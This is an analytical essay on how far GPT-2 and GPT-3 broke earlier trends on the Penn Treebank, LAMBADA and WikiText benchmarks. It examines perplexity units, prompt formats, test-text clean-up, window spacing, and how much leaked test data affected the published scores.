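GPT-3's margin is 10.8 points over BERT-Large-CAS's 31.34, instead of 15.3 over GPT-2. If BERT-Large-CAS is the last record before GPT-3 and the baseline runs from 2014 to April 2019, GPT-3 was 1.0 years ahead on the logarithmic scale, compared with 1.9 years if GPT-2 is the last record.

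However, the 31.34 is a perplexity per word part. Wang and colleagues thought the comparison with GPT-2 was fair because GPT-2 also predicts word parts, but Radford and colleagues had converted GPT-2's score to the benchmark's own words. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) gives the conversion:

$$\text{perplexity per word} = (\text{perplexity per part})^{\,\text{parts}/\text{words}}$$

BERT-Large-CAS beats GPT-2's 35.76 only if splitting words into parts lengthens the test text by less than about 4%. Penn Treebank's vocabulary consists of common words, most of which would stay whole, but nearly one token in twenty is the placeholder for rare words. Splitting each placeholder in two would be enough to reach the 4% limit.

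Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM for comparison, which allows a rough estimate of BERT-Large-CAS's score per word. Using BERT's word parts, the LSTM scored 38.04, which was 17.8 points better than the original word-based version, and they attributed the difference mainly to the change of vocabulary. If the difference comes entirely from counting word parts instead of words, the text has about 10.5% more parts than words, and BERT-Large-CAS's score becomes roughly 45 per word. This estimate could be off by several points, because the new vocabulary may also have made the LSTM better or worse at predicting the text. Even so, GPT-2 probably still held the per-word record when GPT-3 appeared.

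The comparison in the GPT-3 paper was therefore better than it looks on a leaderboard, where a perplexity of 31.3 falls between those of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The more important omission is which text each model was trained on. *Language Modelling on Penn Treebank (Word Level)*, a leaderboard that doesn't include GPT-2 or GPT-3, lists 31 models and marks only BERT-Large-CAS as using extra data. The best model trained only on the benchmark's own text was an LSTM from September 2019 with a perplexity of 44.8, which GPT-3 beat by 24 points.

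### Barnett's estimate

In 2021, the forecaster Matthew Barnett used a chart of Penn Treebank scores to argue that GPT-3 broke the trend, though not shockingly. He estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another one or two years. He suggested that OpenAI may have seen a chance to get about two years ahead of everyone by putting a lot of compute into a language model.

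His estimate agrees well with the logarithmic trends that include GPT-2, which give GPT-3 a lead of 1.9 years, or 1.0 if the 31.34 is taken at face value. Using the leaderboard's wrong date for the 46.34 leads to a similar result, since a logarithmic trend from September 2014 to that score in August 2017 would make GPT-2 exactly on time and GPT-3 early by 1.9 years. With the corrected date and a baseline that ends before GPT-2, GPT-3's lead is closer to three years.

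A chart like Barnett's is good evidence that GPT-3's score was less than five years ahead of the trend in the best published scores. But it can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute or more training text, since all three lower perplexity. It also treats LSTMs trained on under a million words and models trained on billions as successive attempts at the same task. The main objection in the replies to Barnett was about whether perplexity was the right measure to chart.

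Barnett also held that competent observers in 2018 could have predicted the result by extending such charts, but doing so would have given the right answer only if they ignored the slowdown at the time. One small record of what forecasters expected around then is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019*, for which 33 people gave a combined prediction of 39.6. The question resolved at 50.1, the score NLP-progress lists for that year's best LSTM without dynamic evaluation. GPT-2's 35.76 apparently didn't count. The forecasters' error is hard to interpret because they may have been wrong about progress or may have had a different kind of model in mind.

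### After GPT-3

The slowdown continued among models trained only on the benchmark. *Contextual Temperature for Language Modeling* (2020) reported a perplexity of 47.42 six months after GPT-3 and still compared its result with the LSTMs of 2017. The best score on NLP-progress is 42.9, from 2022, which is less than five points below the record of November 2017. On a logarithmic scale, the yearly rate of improvement between those two records was about a seventh of the earlier rate. Researchers had less reason to work on the benchmark after GPT-2, but the slowdown began more than a year before GPT-2, so loss of interest can't fully explain it.

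Among models allowed to use any text, GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 is still the best on OpenCodePapers, whose latest entry, an average of several models from November 2023, scored 47.31. The logarithmic trend from 2014 to 2017 would have reached 20.5 around the end of March 2023, so the lack of new records until then was compatible with a return to that trend. After that date the trend is below 20.5, but the leaderboard has no scores that low, most likely because developers of large models had stopped reporting this benchmark.

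In *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (2021), Barnett invited forecasts on Metaculus of the best Penn Treebank perplexity by the end of 2024. The median of 18 forecasters was 19.9, barely below what GPT-3 had already achieved. Continuing the old logarithmic pace from GPT-3's score would have led to about 10. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 12.7 to 20.4, and Metaculus eventually annulled the question.

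## Records on LAMBADA

GPT-2 and GPT-3 made their largest gains on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage from a novel. GPT-2 lowered the perplexity on that word from a reported 99.8 to 8.63, but raised the record accuracy only from 59.2% to 63.2%. GPT-3 then raised the record from 68.0% to 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot. GPT-2 was about half a year ahead of the trend in record accuracy, while GPT-3 was one to two years ahead zero-shot and three to five years ahead few-shot.

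### Why models did badly before GPT-2

Paperno and colleagues deliberately chose passages that language models got wrong. Before showing a passage to people, they ran four simple models on it and discarded it if any of them gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Perplexity on a single word is one divided by the probability the model gives it, so all four models were certain to have a perplexity above 571 on the finished test.

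Paperno and colleagues then tested other similar models, which also did badly. The best perplexity was 768, from a model that counts word sequences and keeps a cache of recent words. An LSTM had a perplexity of 5,357, and guessing at random from the vocabulary would give 60,000. On unfiltered passages from the same novels, the LSTM had a perplexity of 149 and got 22% of the last words right.

Paperno and colleagues wrote of LAMBADA that standard models were "bound to fail on it by design", so the scores below 1% make the models of 2016 look worse than they were. Some of the later improvement probably came from models that didn't share the weaknesses of the four models used to filter the dataset.

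More than 80% of the answers appear earlier in the passage, and 48% are names. In one passage, several people discuss a craftsman, and the missing word is the name of the last speaker. Picking a random capitalized word from a passage gives the right answer 7.3% of the time, more often than any language model Paperno and colleagues tried. Other passages require an inference. In one, a breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water almost makes up for the lack of something, and the reader has to work out that it is coffee.

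### Choosing a word from the passage

In October 2016, Zewei Chu and colleagues treated LAMBADA as a reading comprehension task, in which the model picks its answer from the words in the passage. They trained only on passages that contain the answer. Their model reached 49% accuracy, even though it could not correctly answer the 18% of test passages that don't contain the answer.

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) tested the same types of network in two ways, first as ordinary language models and then picking the answer from the words in the passage, which was much easier. A standard Transformer went from 0% to 40%, an LSTM from 0% to 20%, and the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, from 19% to 56%.

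*Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension* (Hoang, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) set the last record before GPT-2, 59.23%. Its recurrent network scores each word in the passage as a possible answer, and if a word occurs more than once, adds up the scores of its occurrences. Hoang, Wiseman and Rush gave the network information about which words were people's names and who was probably speaking, and also trained it to predict repeated names. The network can only answer with a word from the passage, so it got about 72% of the passages it could solve right.

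| First posted | Model | Accuracy | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Random capitalized word | 7.3% | Words in the passage |
| October 2016 | Chu and colleagues' reader | 49.0% | Words in the passage |
| March 2017 | MAGE, a recurrent reader | 51.6% | Words in the passage |
| April 2018 | Reader that links mentions of the same person | 55.7% | Words in the passage |
| July 2018 | Universal Transformer | 56.3% | Words in the passage |
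| October 2018 | Hoang and colleagues' reader | 59.2% | Words in the passage |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 63.2% | Any but very common words |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | 66.5% | Any word |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | 68.0% | Any word |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, zero-shot | 76.2% | Any word |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, few-shot | 86.4% | Any word |

### The size of GPT-2's jump in accuracy

GPT-2 scored 52.66% without any restriction on its answers. Radford and colleagues compared this with the Universal Transformer's 19%, the best earlier score for a model predicting the word in the ordinary way. The 34-point gain puts GPT-2 about three years ahead of the trend among ordinary language models, but that trend consists of only two scores, one below 1% in 2016 and the 19% in 2018.

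GPT-2's accuracy of 52.66% was still well below the overall record. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers were valid continuations of the sentence but couldn't have ended it. For example, one passage ends with "I've always loved dancing", and the model has to predict "dancing". It could reasonably predict "to" instead, because it isn't told that only one word is left.

To correct for this, Radford and colleagues added a filter that prevents GPT-2 from answering with very common words, known as stop words. Accuracy rose by more than ten points, to 63.24%, with no change to the model. GPT-2 wouldn't have held the accuracy record without the filter.

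The filter doesn't seem unfair, because the previous record holders had more help. They chose from the few dozen words in the passage, and Cheng and Erk (2019) report in *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* that these systems' training data also excluded passages ending in stop words. Radford and colleagues note that limiting GPT-2 to words in the passage would have lowered its score, because it could sometimes produce a correct answer that the passage didn't contain.

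From March 2017 to October 2018, the record rose by 7.6 points, or 4.8 points a year. At that pace, GPT-2's four-point gain would have taken ten months, but it took just over four. The difference is the half-year lead given above. This estimate combines scores obtained under different rules, but it measures how quickly the best published accuracy was rising.

Specialized models caught up with GPT-2 within nine months. Cheng and Erk trained a reading comprehension model to connect words that refer to the same person, such as "he" and "Tony". The model averaged 63.71% over four training runs. It has 2.6 million adjustable parameters, or 96 million counting the fixed word representations it uses, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. They presented this as a new record, although Megatron-LM had a higher score by then. GPT-2's accuracy was therefore not far beyond what researchers could reach with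 a much smaller model built for the task, though GPT-2 had the advantage of not needing to be built for it.

GPT-2's architecture doesn't explain its jump over earlier language models. GPT-2 is a fairly standard Transformer, and Dehghani and colleagues' standard Transformer had a perplexity of 7,321. Even the smallest of OpenAI's four models had a perplexity of 35 and, with the filter, an accuracy of 46%, so the jump didn't require billions of parameters. The model's training text, long context and training compute may all have contributed.

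### Where the perplexity of 99.8 came from

Radford and colleagues give 99.8 as the previous record perplexity on LAMBADA and cite Grave and colleagues, whose LAMBADA results don't include that number. Grave and colleagues report 138 on the development passages, which researchers use for tuning, and 129 on unfiltered passages, but give no score for the test passages. Their closest number is 99.9, a text8 score that appears beside the LAMBADA results. Radford and colleagues may have copied the wrong figure, or they may have had a result that Grave and colleagues didn't publish.

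If it was a mistake, it understated GPT-2's improvement. The lowest perplexity documented on the test passages before GPT-2 was the Universal Transformer's 142, so GPT-2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 16 instead of 12.

The 138 is an unusual baseline because it depends on a cache of recent words. Grave and colleagues' LSTM had a perplexity of 4,088 without the cache, and adding it divided this by 30, a larger improvement than GPT-2 made. The cache helped so much because most LAMBADA answers have already appeared in the passage. On unfiltered passages, where only 14% of answers have, the same cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. The earlier models had also trained on novels and used a fixed vocabulary, while GPT-2 had trained on web pages and could produce any word.

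These few scores can't support an estimate in years. The best perplexities on the development passages were 768 in June 2016, 138 in December 2016 and 134 in July 2018. On the logarithmic scale, they give the following leads for GPT-2:

| Baseline period | GPT-2's lead in years |
|---|---|
| June to December 2016 | −1.4 |
| June 2016 to July 2018 | 2.6 |
| December 2016 to July 2018 | 146 |

GPT-2 was either more than a year late or far enough ahead to count as a large break under the AI Impacts definition. The last row is so high because perplexity fell by only four points in the nineteen months before July 2018. Most teams at the time worked on the reading comprehension version and reported only accuracy, so the slow decline probably reflects where researchers put their effort more than how hard further progress was.

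GPT-2's improvement on LAMBADA was real and very large, though it is hard to say how many years ahead of the trend it was. A perplexity of 142 means giving the right word a typical probability of 0.7%, while GPT-2's 8.63 means nearly 12%. Even from the lower starting point of 99.8, GPT-2 cut the loss by 53%, compared with 21% on WikiText-2.

### Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG

The next two records came from larger models of the same type as GPT-2. *Megatron-LM* reports 66.51% for its model with 8.3 billion parameters. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, reached 67.98%, according to the newsletter item *bigger is better*.

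GPT-2's 63.24% is not directly comparable with these scores because it relied on a common-word filter. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* notes that neither newer model used one. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 52.66%, so Megatron-LM's gain was about 14 points rather than three.

### GPT-3 and the fill-in-the-blank prompt

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA in two formats. In the zero-shot test, GPT-3 predicted the next word from the passage, as GPT-2 had. In the few-shot test, they turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise and began the prompt with 15 completed examples from the development set.

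The illustration begins "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", followed by a blank, an arrow and the answer, Bob. In the next exercise, George bought some baseball equipment, listed as a ball, a glove and a blank. The prompt ends after the arrow, and the model has to supply the missing word.

The completed exercises indicate that the answer is always one word that finishes the sentence. The common-word filter only approximates this constraint, since it still permits an uncommon adjective that leaves the sentence incomplete. With the exercises in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4% and its perplexity fell from 3.00 to 1.92. Cheng and Erk cite an estimate of 86% for human readers, so GPT-3 roughly matched human accuracy.

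A single completed exercise made GPT-3 worse, lowering its accuracy to 72.5%. Brown and colleagues suggest that models need several examples to recognize the pattern. The effect of the prompt also depends on the size of the model:

| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot gain over zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7% | 22.0% | 22.0% | −20.7 |
| 350 million | 54.3% | 47.1% | 40.4% | −13.9 |
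| 760 million | about 60% | 52.6% | 63.2% | about +3 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 58.3% | 57.0% | −6.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 61.1% | 78.1% | +11.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3% | 65.4% | 79.1% | +8.8 |
| 13 billion | 72.5% | 69.0% | 81.3% | +8.8 |
| 175 billion | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | +10.2 |

The smallest GPT-3 model loses half its accuracy when given few-shot examples, presumably because the unfamiliar format hurts more than the examples help. Between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy rises by 21 points, while zero-shot accuracy rises by only 3.5. Above that size, the few-shot prompt raises every model's accuracy by about ten points.

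With the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat Turing-NLG, which is six times as large, by ten points. A good part of the few-shot record therefore came from a better prompt. Judging by the GPT-3 versions of comparable size, Turing-NLG might have scored around 80% if Microsoft had used a similar prompt. GPT-2 would probably not have benefited, because it is close in size to the 1.3-billion version, which did worse with the prompt, and its window of 1,024 tokens couldn't have held 15 passages of about 75 tokens each.

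Later researchers found another way to improve the scores of finished models. *Coherence boosting* (2021) describes running a model twice, once on the whole passage and once on only the last few words, and combining the two predictions:

$$\text{score}(w) = p_{\text{whole}}(w)\cdot p_{\text{short}}(w)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha<0$$

$\alpha$ is negative, so a word scores lower if it seems likely from the last few words alone. This suits LAMBADA, where people couldn't guess the answer from the last sentence. The correction greatly reduced the errors of GPT-2 and GPT-3 without any retraining, and larger models needed less of it. Accuracy on LAMBADA therefore depends on both the model and how the tester extracts an answer.

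### How far GPT-3 was ahead

The accuracy records are frequent enough to estimate a rough trend, unlike the perplexity records. The table shows GPT-3's lead in years for several baselines, calculated from plain percentages.

| Baseline period | Points per year | Zero-shot lead | Few-shot lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to October 2018 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| March 2017 to February 2020 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
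| February 2019 to February 2020 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| September 2019 to February 2020 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| February 2019 to February 2020, GPT-2 without its filter | 15.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The first four rows agree fairly well. None shows a lead close to the ten years that would count as a moderate break, and the zero-shot leads are similar to Barnett's estimate of one or two years for Penn Treebank. Percentage points become harder to gain as accuracy nears 100%, so a straight-line trend may understate the few-shot lead. Using the log odds of a right answer instead raises the leads in the second row to 1.5 and 4.4 years.

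The last row compares only language models that could answer with any word. Their accuracy had risen by 15 points in the year after GPT-2, and GPT-3's zero-shot score was only a few months ahead of that pace. This is the fairest baseline for judging progress in language models, but it covers only one year. Some LAMBADA passages were in GPT-3's training text, although Brown and colleagues estimated that this had a negligible effect on the zero-shot score.

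### The argument about diminishing returns

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman et al., 2020), which appeared a month before GPT-3, used LAMBADA to argue that larger language models were bringing diminishing returns. GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG all scored below 68%, within a few points of each other. Turing-NLG had twice as many parameters as Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 points higher. The paper concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

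They argued more broadly that a model can't learn everything about meaning from text. For example, they asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Text might show that oranges and baseballs both roll, but Bisk and colleagues thought a model would need to see and handle the objects to learn how their textures and weights compare, or how much force each can take. They therefore recommended adding perception, physical action and social interaction.

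Brown and colleagues replied that scaling was still promising, citing GPT-3's zero-shot score, which was eight points above Turing-NLG's. GPT-3 has ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG, so the gain works out to 2.4 points per doubling of parameters, more than the gain from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG.

That comparison overstates the effect of size. The 13-billion version of GPT-3 is smaller than Turing-NLG and already scored 72.5%, so more than half of the eight points must have come from something else, such as the training text. Zero-shot returns did diminish within the GPT-3 family. Going from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters added 21 points, the next tenfold increase added 9, and the final thirteenfold increase added less than 4, or about one point per doubling. That is less than the gain that Bisk and colleagues had found disappointing.

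*Scaling Language Models* (2021) found a similar pattern in the Gopher family of models, the largest of which has 280 billion parameters. The developers had removed LAMBADA from the training text. Accuracy rose from 51.9% at 417 million parameters to 68.5% at 7.1 billion, but a further fortyfold increase in size raised it only to 74.5%.

Bisk and colleagues were right that zero-shot accuracy was flattening, although their comparison exaggerated the flattening by using GPT-2's filtered score. Their explanation is less convincing. If the remaining errors had come mainly from a lack of experience of the world, adding 15 completed examples to the prompt could not have removed 43% of GPT-3's errors. Many of those errors occurred because nothing in the zero-shot prompt indicated that the next word had to end the sentence. Few-shot accuracy also flattened less. Going from 13 to 175 billion parameters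 removed 27% of the remaining few-shot errors, compared with 13% of the zero-shot errors. Meanwhile, loss on ordinary text kept falling smoothly as models grew.

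## How text preparation and leaked test data change the scores

GPT-2's record on WikiText-103 depended on how OpenAI prepared the test text. It beat the previous record by 0.82 points of perplexity, or 4.5%, and several ordinary testing choices can change perplexity by 10% or more. The jumps on WikiText-2 and LAMBADA are too large for these choices to explain. Contamination (test text that is also in the training data) seems to have added little to either model's published scores, but it led OpenAI to drop most of the benchmarks that would have allowed a comparison between the two.

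### From word parts to words

A model that predicts word parts gives a whole word the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a model cuts "The cat meowed" into "The", "cat", "me" and "owed", and gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/2. The probability of "meowed" is then 1/64 × 1/2, or 1/128. The four parts cost 3, 4, 6 and 1 bits, which add up to 14. The perplexity depends on whether the tester divides by four parts or three words:

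$$2^{14/4}\approx 11.3 \text{ per part}, \qquad 2^{14/3}\approx 25.4 \text{ per word}$$

The gap is smaller on real text, where most words stay whole. WikiText-103's test text has 245,566 words, and splitting it with a vocabulary like GPT-2's gives about 270,000 parts, or 1.10 per word. At that ratio, GPT-2's published perplexity of 17.48 per word corresponds to about 13.5 per part.

Perplexities may not be comparable when models divide text into different units. Ho and colleagues, who compiled published perplexities for hundreds of models, estimate that switching from words to word parts can lower perplexity by about 30%. They base this on an LSTM that Wang and colleagues retrained with BERT's vocabulary. Much of that drop probably comes from the change of unit, because the LSTM's new score, like BERT-Large-CAS's, is calculated per word part, not per word. The choice of word parts also matters,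 since the LSTM scored 38.04 on Penn Treebank with BERT's parts and 44.92 with those of OpenAI's first GPT model.

GPT-2's published scores don't have this problem. Brown and colleagues compare GPT-3's score of 20.5 on Penn Treebank directly with GPT-2's, which implies that they used the same unit for both. If the 20.5 were per word part, it would be about 28 per word, and GPT-3's lead over the logarithmic trend from 2014 to 2017 would shrink from 2.8 years to less than one.

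### Cleaning up the benchmark text

The benchmarks put spaces before punctuation marks and split contractions in two, so a sentence might read "The cat did n't move ." GPT-2 had learned from web pages, where this formatting is rare. Radford and colleagues therefore wrote programs that turned the text back into something like "The cat didn't move." before GPT-2 predicted it.

The programs are reversible, so anyone can recover the benchmark's exact text from the cleaned version. If they weren't, a tester could improve a score by removing whatever is hard to predict. For example, the tester could delete every placeholder, and the cleaned text wouldn't show where they had been. Because a reversible program removes no information, the probability of the cleaned text is a fair substitute for that of the original. The tester still divides by the original number of words.

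The clean-up lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. Without it, GPT-2 would have scored between 20.0 and 22.5 on WikiText-103, worse than the record of 18.3. Ho and colleagues put the effect on this benchmark at about 10%, which would place GPT-2 at 19.4, still worse than the record. GPT-2 would have been four to eight months behind the logarithmic trend since December 2016 instead of on it.

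The record is legitimate despite the clean-up. Earlier record holders had learned the benchmark's conventions from 103 million words of training text, so they probably had little to gain from the clean-up. Radford and colleagues describe it as a simple form of adaptation to the benchmark. GPT-2 set the record without training on the benchmark, but it needed some help with the format.

With five points added, GPT-2 would still have set its other perplexity records, scoring 23.3 on WikiText-2, where the previous record was 39.14, and 40.8 on Penn Treebank, where it was about 46. But the extra five points would put GPT-2 about three months behind Penn Treebank's logarithmic trend from 2014 to 2017, instead of 0.6 years ahead. Penn Treebank's lower-casing and placeholders for rare words had destroyed information that no program could restore, so GPT-2 had to predict the distorted text.

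Outsiders have had trouble reproducing the published numbers. Lightrun's *Perplexity number of wikitext-103 on gpt-2 don't match the paper* reposts a question from a programmer who got 48.4 on WikiText-103 from the smallest GPT-2 model, compared with the published 37.5, despite dividing by the original number of words. This is one user's result and may reflect a mistake. Still, the same 29% increase would add five points to the largest model's score, which matches the upper end of the range Radford and colleagues give for the clean-up. The developers of a project to retrain GPT-2 from scratch gave up on WikiText-103 as a test, calling it "a total mess" on GitHub.

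### The spacing of test windows

GPT-2 can use at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a tester has to feed it a long text in windows. Cutting the text into separate blocks takes the least computation, but the first token in each block then has no context, and the hundredth has only 99 tokens. The tester can instead let the windows overlap and score only the tokens near the end of each one. If the window moves forward by 512 tokens at a time, every token after the first window has at least 512 tokens of context, but the test takes about twice as much computation.

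*Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide by the AI model distributor Hugging Face, compares the two methods using the second-largest GPT-2 model on WikiText-2. The perplexity is 19.44 with separate blocks and 16.44, or 15% lower, with windows that move by 512 tokens. Ho and colleagues estimate that the effect is usually about 10%. The score from separate blocks is close to the 19.93 that Radford and colleagues published, but this doesn't show that they used separate blocks, because Hugging Face averages over word parts.

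Radford and colleagues don't mention the spacing when they describe the tests. If they used separate blocks, GPT-2's published scores are too high compared with those of recurrent networks, which carry their memory through the whole text. A 15% reduction would put GPT-2 at about 14.8 on WikiText-103, roughly five months ahead of trend.

### Training without Wikipedia

GPT-2's largest disadvantage was probably the lack of Wikipedia in its training data. Radford and colleagues had left it out because so many benchmarks use it. Ho and colleagues say this probably made GPT-2's WikiText score worse relative to later models, which were usually trained on Wikipedia.

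They cite a replication of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters to show the size of the effect. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, while keeping the total amount of training text fixed, lowered perplexity on WikiText by 32%, from 8.27 to 5.59. The drop can't all be attributed to Wikipedia because the other sources changed too. The absolute scores are also suspiciously low, so only the relative change is useful here. They are measured per word part, but even 8.27 would be only about 10 per word, far better than the 17.48 that GPT-2 scored at a similar size.

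GPT-2 would have scored about 11.8 if Wikipedia had helped it by the same percentage. The table compares the score after each separate adjustment with the logarithmic trend from December 2016 to January 2019.

| Source of variation | Estimated size | Effect on GPT-2 | Adjusted WikiText-103 score | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (published score) | – | – | 17.48 | 0.0 |
| Scoring per word part | about 30% in one LSTM | None | 17.48 | 0.0 |
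| Text clean-up | 2.5 to 5 points | Helped | 20.0 to 22.5 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Separate test windows | 10% to 15% | Hurt, if OpenAI used them | about 14.8 | 0.5 |
| No Wikipedia in training | about 32% in one replication | Hurt | about 11.8 | 1.0 |

Even if the last two adjustments applied in full, GPT-2 would have scored about 10 and been a year and a half ahead. So measurement problems could have hidden a modest lead on WikiText-103, but not a ten-year break from the trend.

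Ho and colleagues don't think these inconsistencies undermine their study. They estimate that a year of better algorithms lowers perplexity by around 10%, and they doubt that testing procedures changed enough from year to year to have the same effect. Their argument is reasonable for a trend based on hundreds of scores over a decade, where many of the errors cancel out, but it is less reassuring for a single record with a margin of 4.5%.

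### Overlap between GPT-2's training data and the tests

A model can also score well because the test text was in its training data. Radford and colleagues checked for this by searching WebText for every run of eight words in a test text, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. To search 40 gigabytes quickly, they used Bloom filters, compact indexes that sometimes report a match that isn't there, and limited these false matches to at most one in 100 million checks.

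They did the same with each benchmark's own training text, which gives a useful comparison:

| Benchmark | Test runs found in its own training text | Test runs found in WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| enwik8 | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 | 2.34% | 3.94% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| One Billion Word | 13.19% | 3.75% |

The benchmarks' test sets overlapped by 3.2% on average with WebText, GPT-2's training data, and by 5.9% with the benchmarks' own training sets. Models trained on those sets therefore had more leaked test text, on average, than GPT-2 did. In WikiText-103, for example, one of the 60 test articles is also in the training set, and some editors had reused paragraphs across articles on related subjects, such as battles of the Korean War.

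Many of the matches are common phrases, but Radford and colleagues also found longer duplicated passages. If GPT-2 had predicted 2.42% of WikiText-103 perfectly from memory, which is an extreme assumption, its perplexity on the rest would be about 18.8, and it would lose the record. But the same assumption would raise Transformer-XL's perplexity much more, from 18.3 to about 24.5, so contamination is not a good reason to deny GPT-2 the record.

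Wang and colleagues suspected that WebText still contained text similar to Wikipedia, and thought this might explain GPT-2's strong result on WikiText-2. The 1.63% overlap is far too small to explain such a large improvement. The check would miss similar text that shares no eight-word runs with the test articles, but language models are supposed to learn from similar text.

On LAMBADA, the average overlap with WebText was 1.2%. GPT-2's perplexity was about two points better on passages with more than 15% overlap, but only one passage in 200 had much overlap. Leaving out every passage with any overlap raised the perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and lowered the accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. For the Children's Book Test, Radford and colleagues found that *The Jungle Book*, one of the test books, was in WebText, so they reported results on the validation books instead.

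"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" concludes that overlap between the training and test data gave GPT-2 a small but consistent benefit. GPT-2 also predicted its training text about as well as held-out web pages, which suggests that it had memorized little.

### The benchmarks GPT-3 left out

Brown and colleagues reported GPT-3's results on only two of the eight language modeling datasets OpenAI had used to test GPT-2, Penn Treebank and LAMBADA. GPT-3 was trained on the whole of English Wikipedia about 3.4 times, and that text included the test sets of WikiText-2, WikiText-103, enwik8 and text8. Its training data also contained almost all of the Children's Book Test and a large part of One Billion Word. A GPT-3 score on WikiText would have been as hard to interpret as RETRO's perplexity of 2.4.

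Brown and colleagues had intended to report more results. Before training, they searched the data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test or development set. They removed each match along with about 200 characters around it, and deleted the whole document if this split it into more than ten pieces. They ignored runs found in more than ten documents, since most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate. An earlier version deleted a whole document after a single match, but this removed too many books, for example when a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line from a book.

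The program had a bug that made it fail on long documents such as books. The team found the bug only after training, when they analyzed the overlaps, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" kept Penn Treebank because its newspaper text predates the modern internet. The paper gives no overlap figure for it, so the main evidence against a leak is the text's age. Copies of an old text can still end up online, but the 0.88% overlap with WebText suggests that few had by the end of 2017. A small leak also couldn't explain GPT-3's record. Lowering perplexity from GPT-2's 35.76 to 20.5 cuts the loss by 16%, so if GPT-3 were otherwise no better than GPT-2, it would have had to memorize about a sixth of the test text.

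GPT-3's results are harder to compare with the earlier trend because Brown and colleagues left out some benchmarks, including One Billion Word and WikiText-103, the two on which GPT-2 had done worst against the existing records. They had good reasons for leaving them out, but nobody knows whether GPT-3 would have done better on these two.

### Testing GPT-3 on clean examples

For the benchmarks they kept, Brown and colleagues checked whether contamination had raised the scores. They flagged an example if it shared even one run of words with the training data. For most benchmarks the run was between 8 and 13 words long, depending on the length of the examples, and for LAMBADA it was 13. They then scored GPT-3 on the remaining, clean examples. If the clean examples are otherwise just as hard as the flagged ones, then

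$$\text{effect of leakage} = \text{score on all examples} - \text{score on clean examples}$$

On LAMBADA, they flagged 2,209 of the 5,153 test passages, or 43%. Many of these were real leaks, unlike on several other benchmarks where most of the matches were harmless. The passages come from novels, and the filter had failed on books, so the bug is a likely cause. GPT-3's accuracy hardly differed:

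| Format | All passages | Flagged | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| Without blanks | 77.8% | 78.5% | 77.2% |

By the formula, leakage added 0.4 points in the first format and 0.6 in the second. Chance alone could explain the small gaps between flagged and clean passages. In the first row, the gap is 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points for this many passages. At the upper end of that margin, leakage would have added 1.2 points, far less than the 18 points by which GPT-3's few-shot score beat the previous record.

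Several facts might explain why so much overlap has so little effect. A single 13-word match is enough to flag a passage of about 75 tokens, so the training data may not contain the whole passage or the missing word. The fill-in-the-blank format also differs from the text of the novel, which makes the answer harder to reproduce from memory. And GPT-3 trained on most of its text at most a few times. It went through one of its two book collections about twice and less than half of the other. Its loss was only slightly lower on training text than on new text, and this gap barely grew with model size.

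### What the clean-subset test can miss

The test assumes that flagged and clean examples are equally hard, which may not hold for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. GPT-3 got 89.9% of the flagged examples right and 79.3% of the clean ones. Memorization could explain the gap, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop on the clean examples. Brown and colleagues suspect that the question writers had copied the easier questions from web pages. They couldn't prove this, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

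The same bias could instead hide memorization. If the flagged LAMBADA passages were harder than the clean ones, memorization might have made up the difference in GPT-3's scores. For this to explain half of the 18-point few-shot gain, the flagged passages would have to be about 20 points harder for a model that hadn't seen them, or about 9 points harder to explain half of the eight-point zero-shot gain. Small models should then have done much worse on the flagged passages, but across the benchmarks, Brown and colleagues found no noticeable difference between small and large models in how scores changed on the clean examples.

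Some benchmarks have too few clean examples to test. On QuAC, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, only 38 of 7,353 examples were clean. When Brown and colleagues inspected the matches by hand, they found that GPT-3's training data contained the articles but not the questions and answers. The method also flags too many examples because it searches all the web text they collected, although GPT-3 trained on only about 40% of it.

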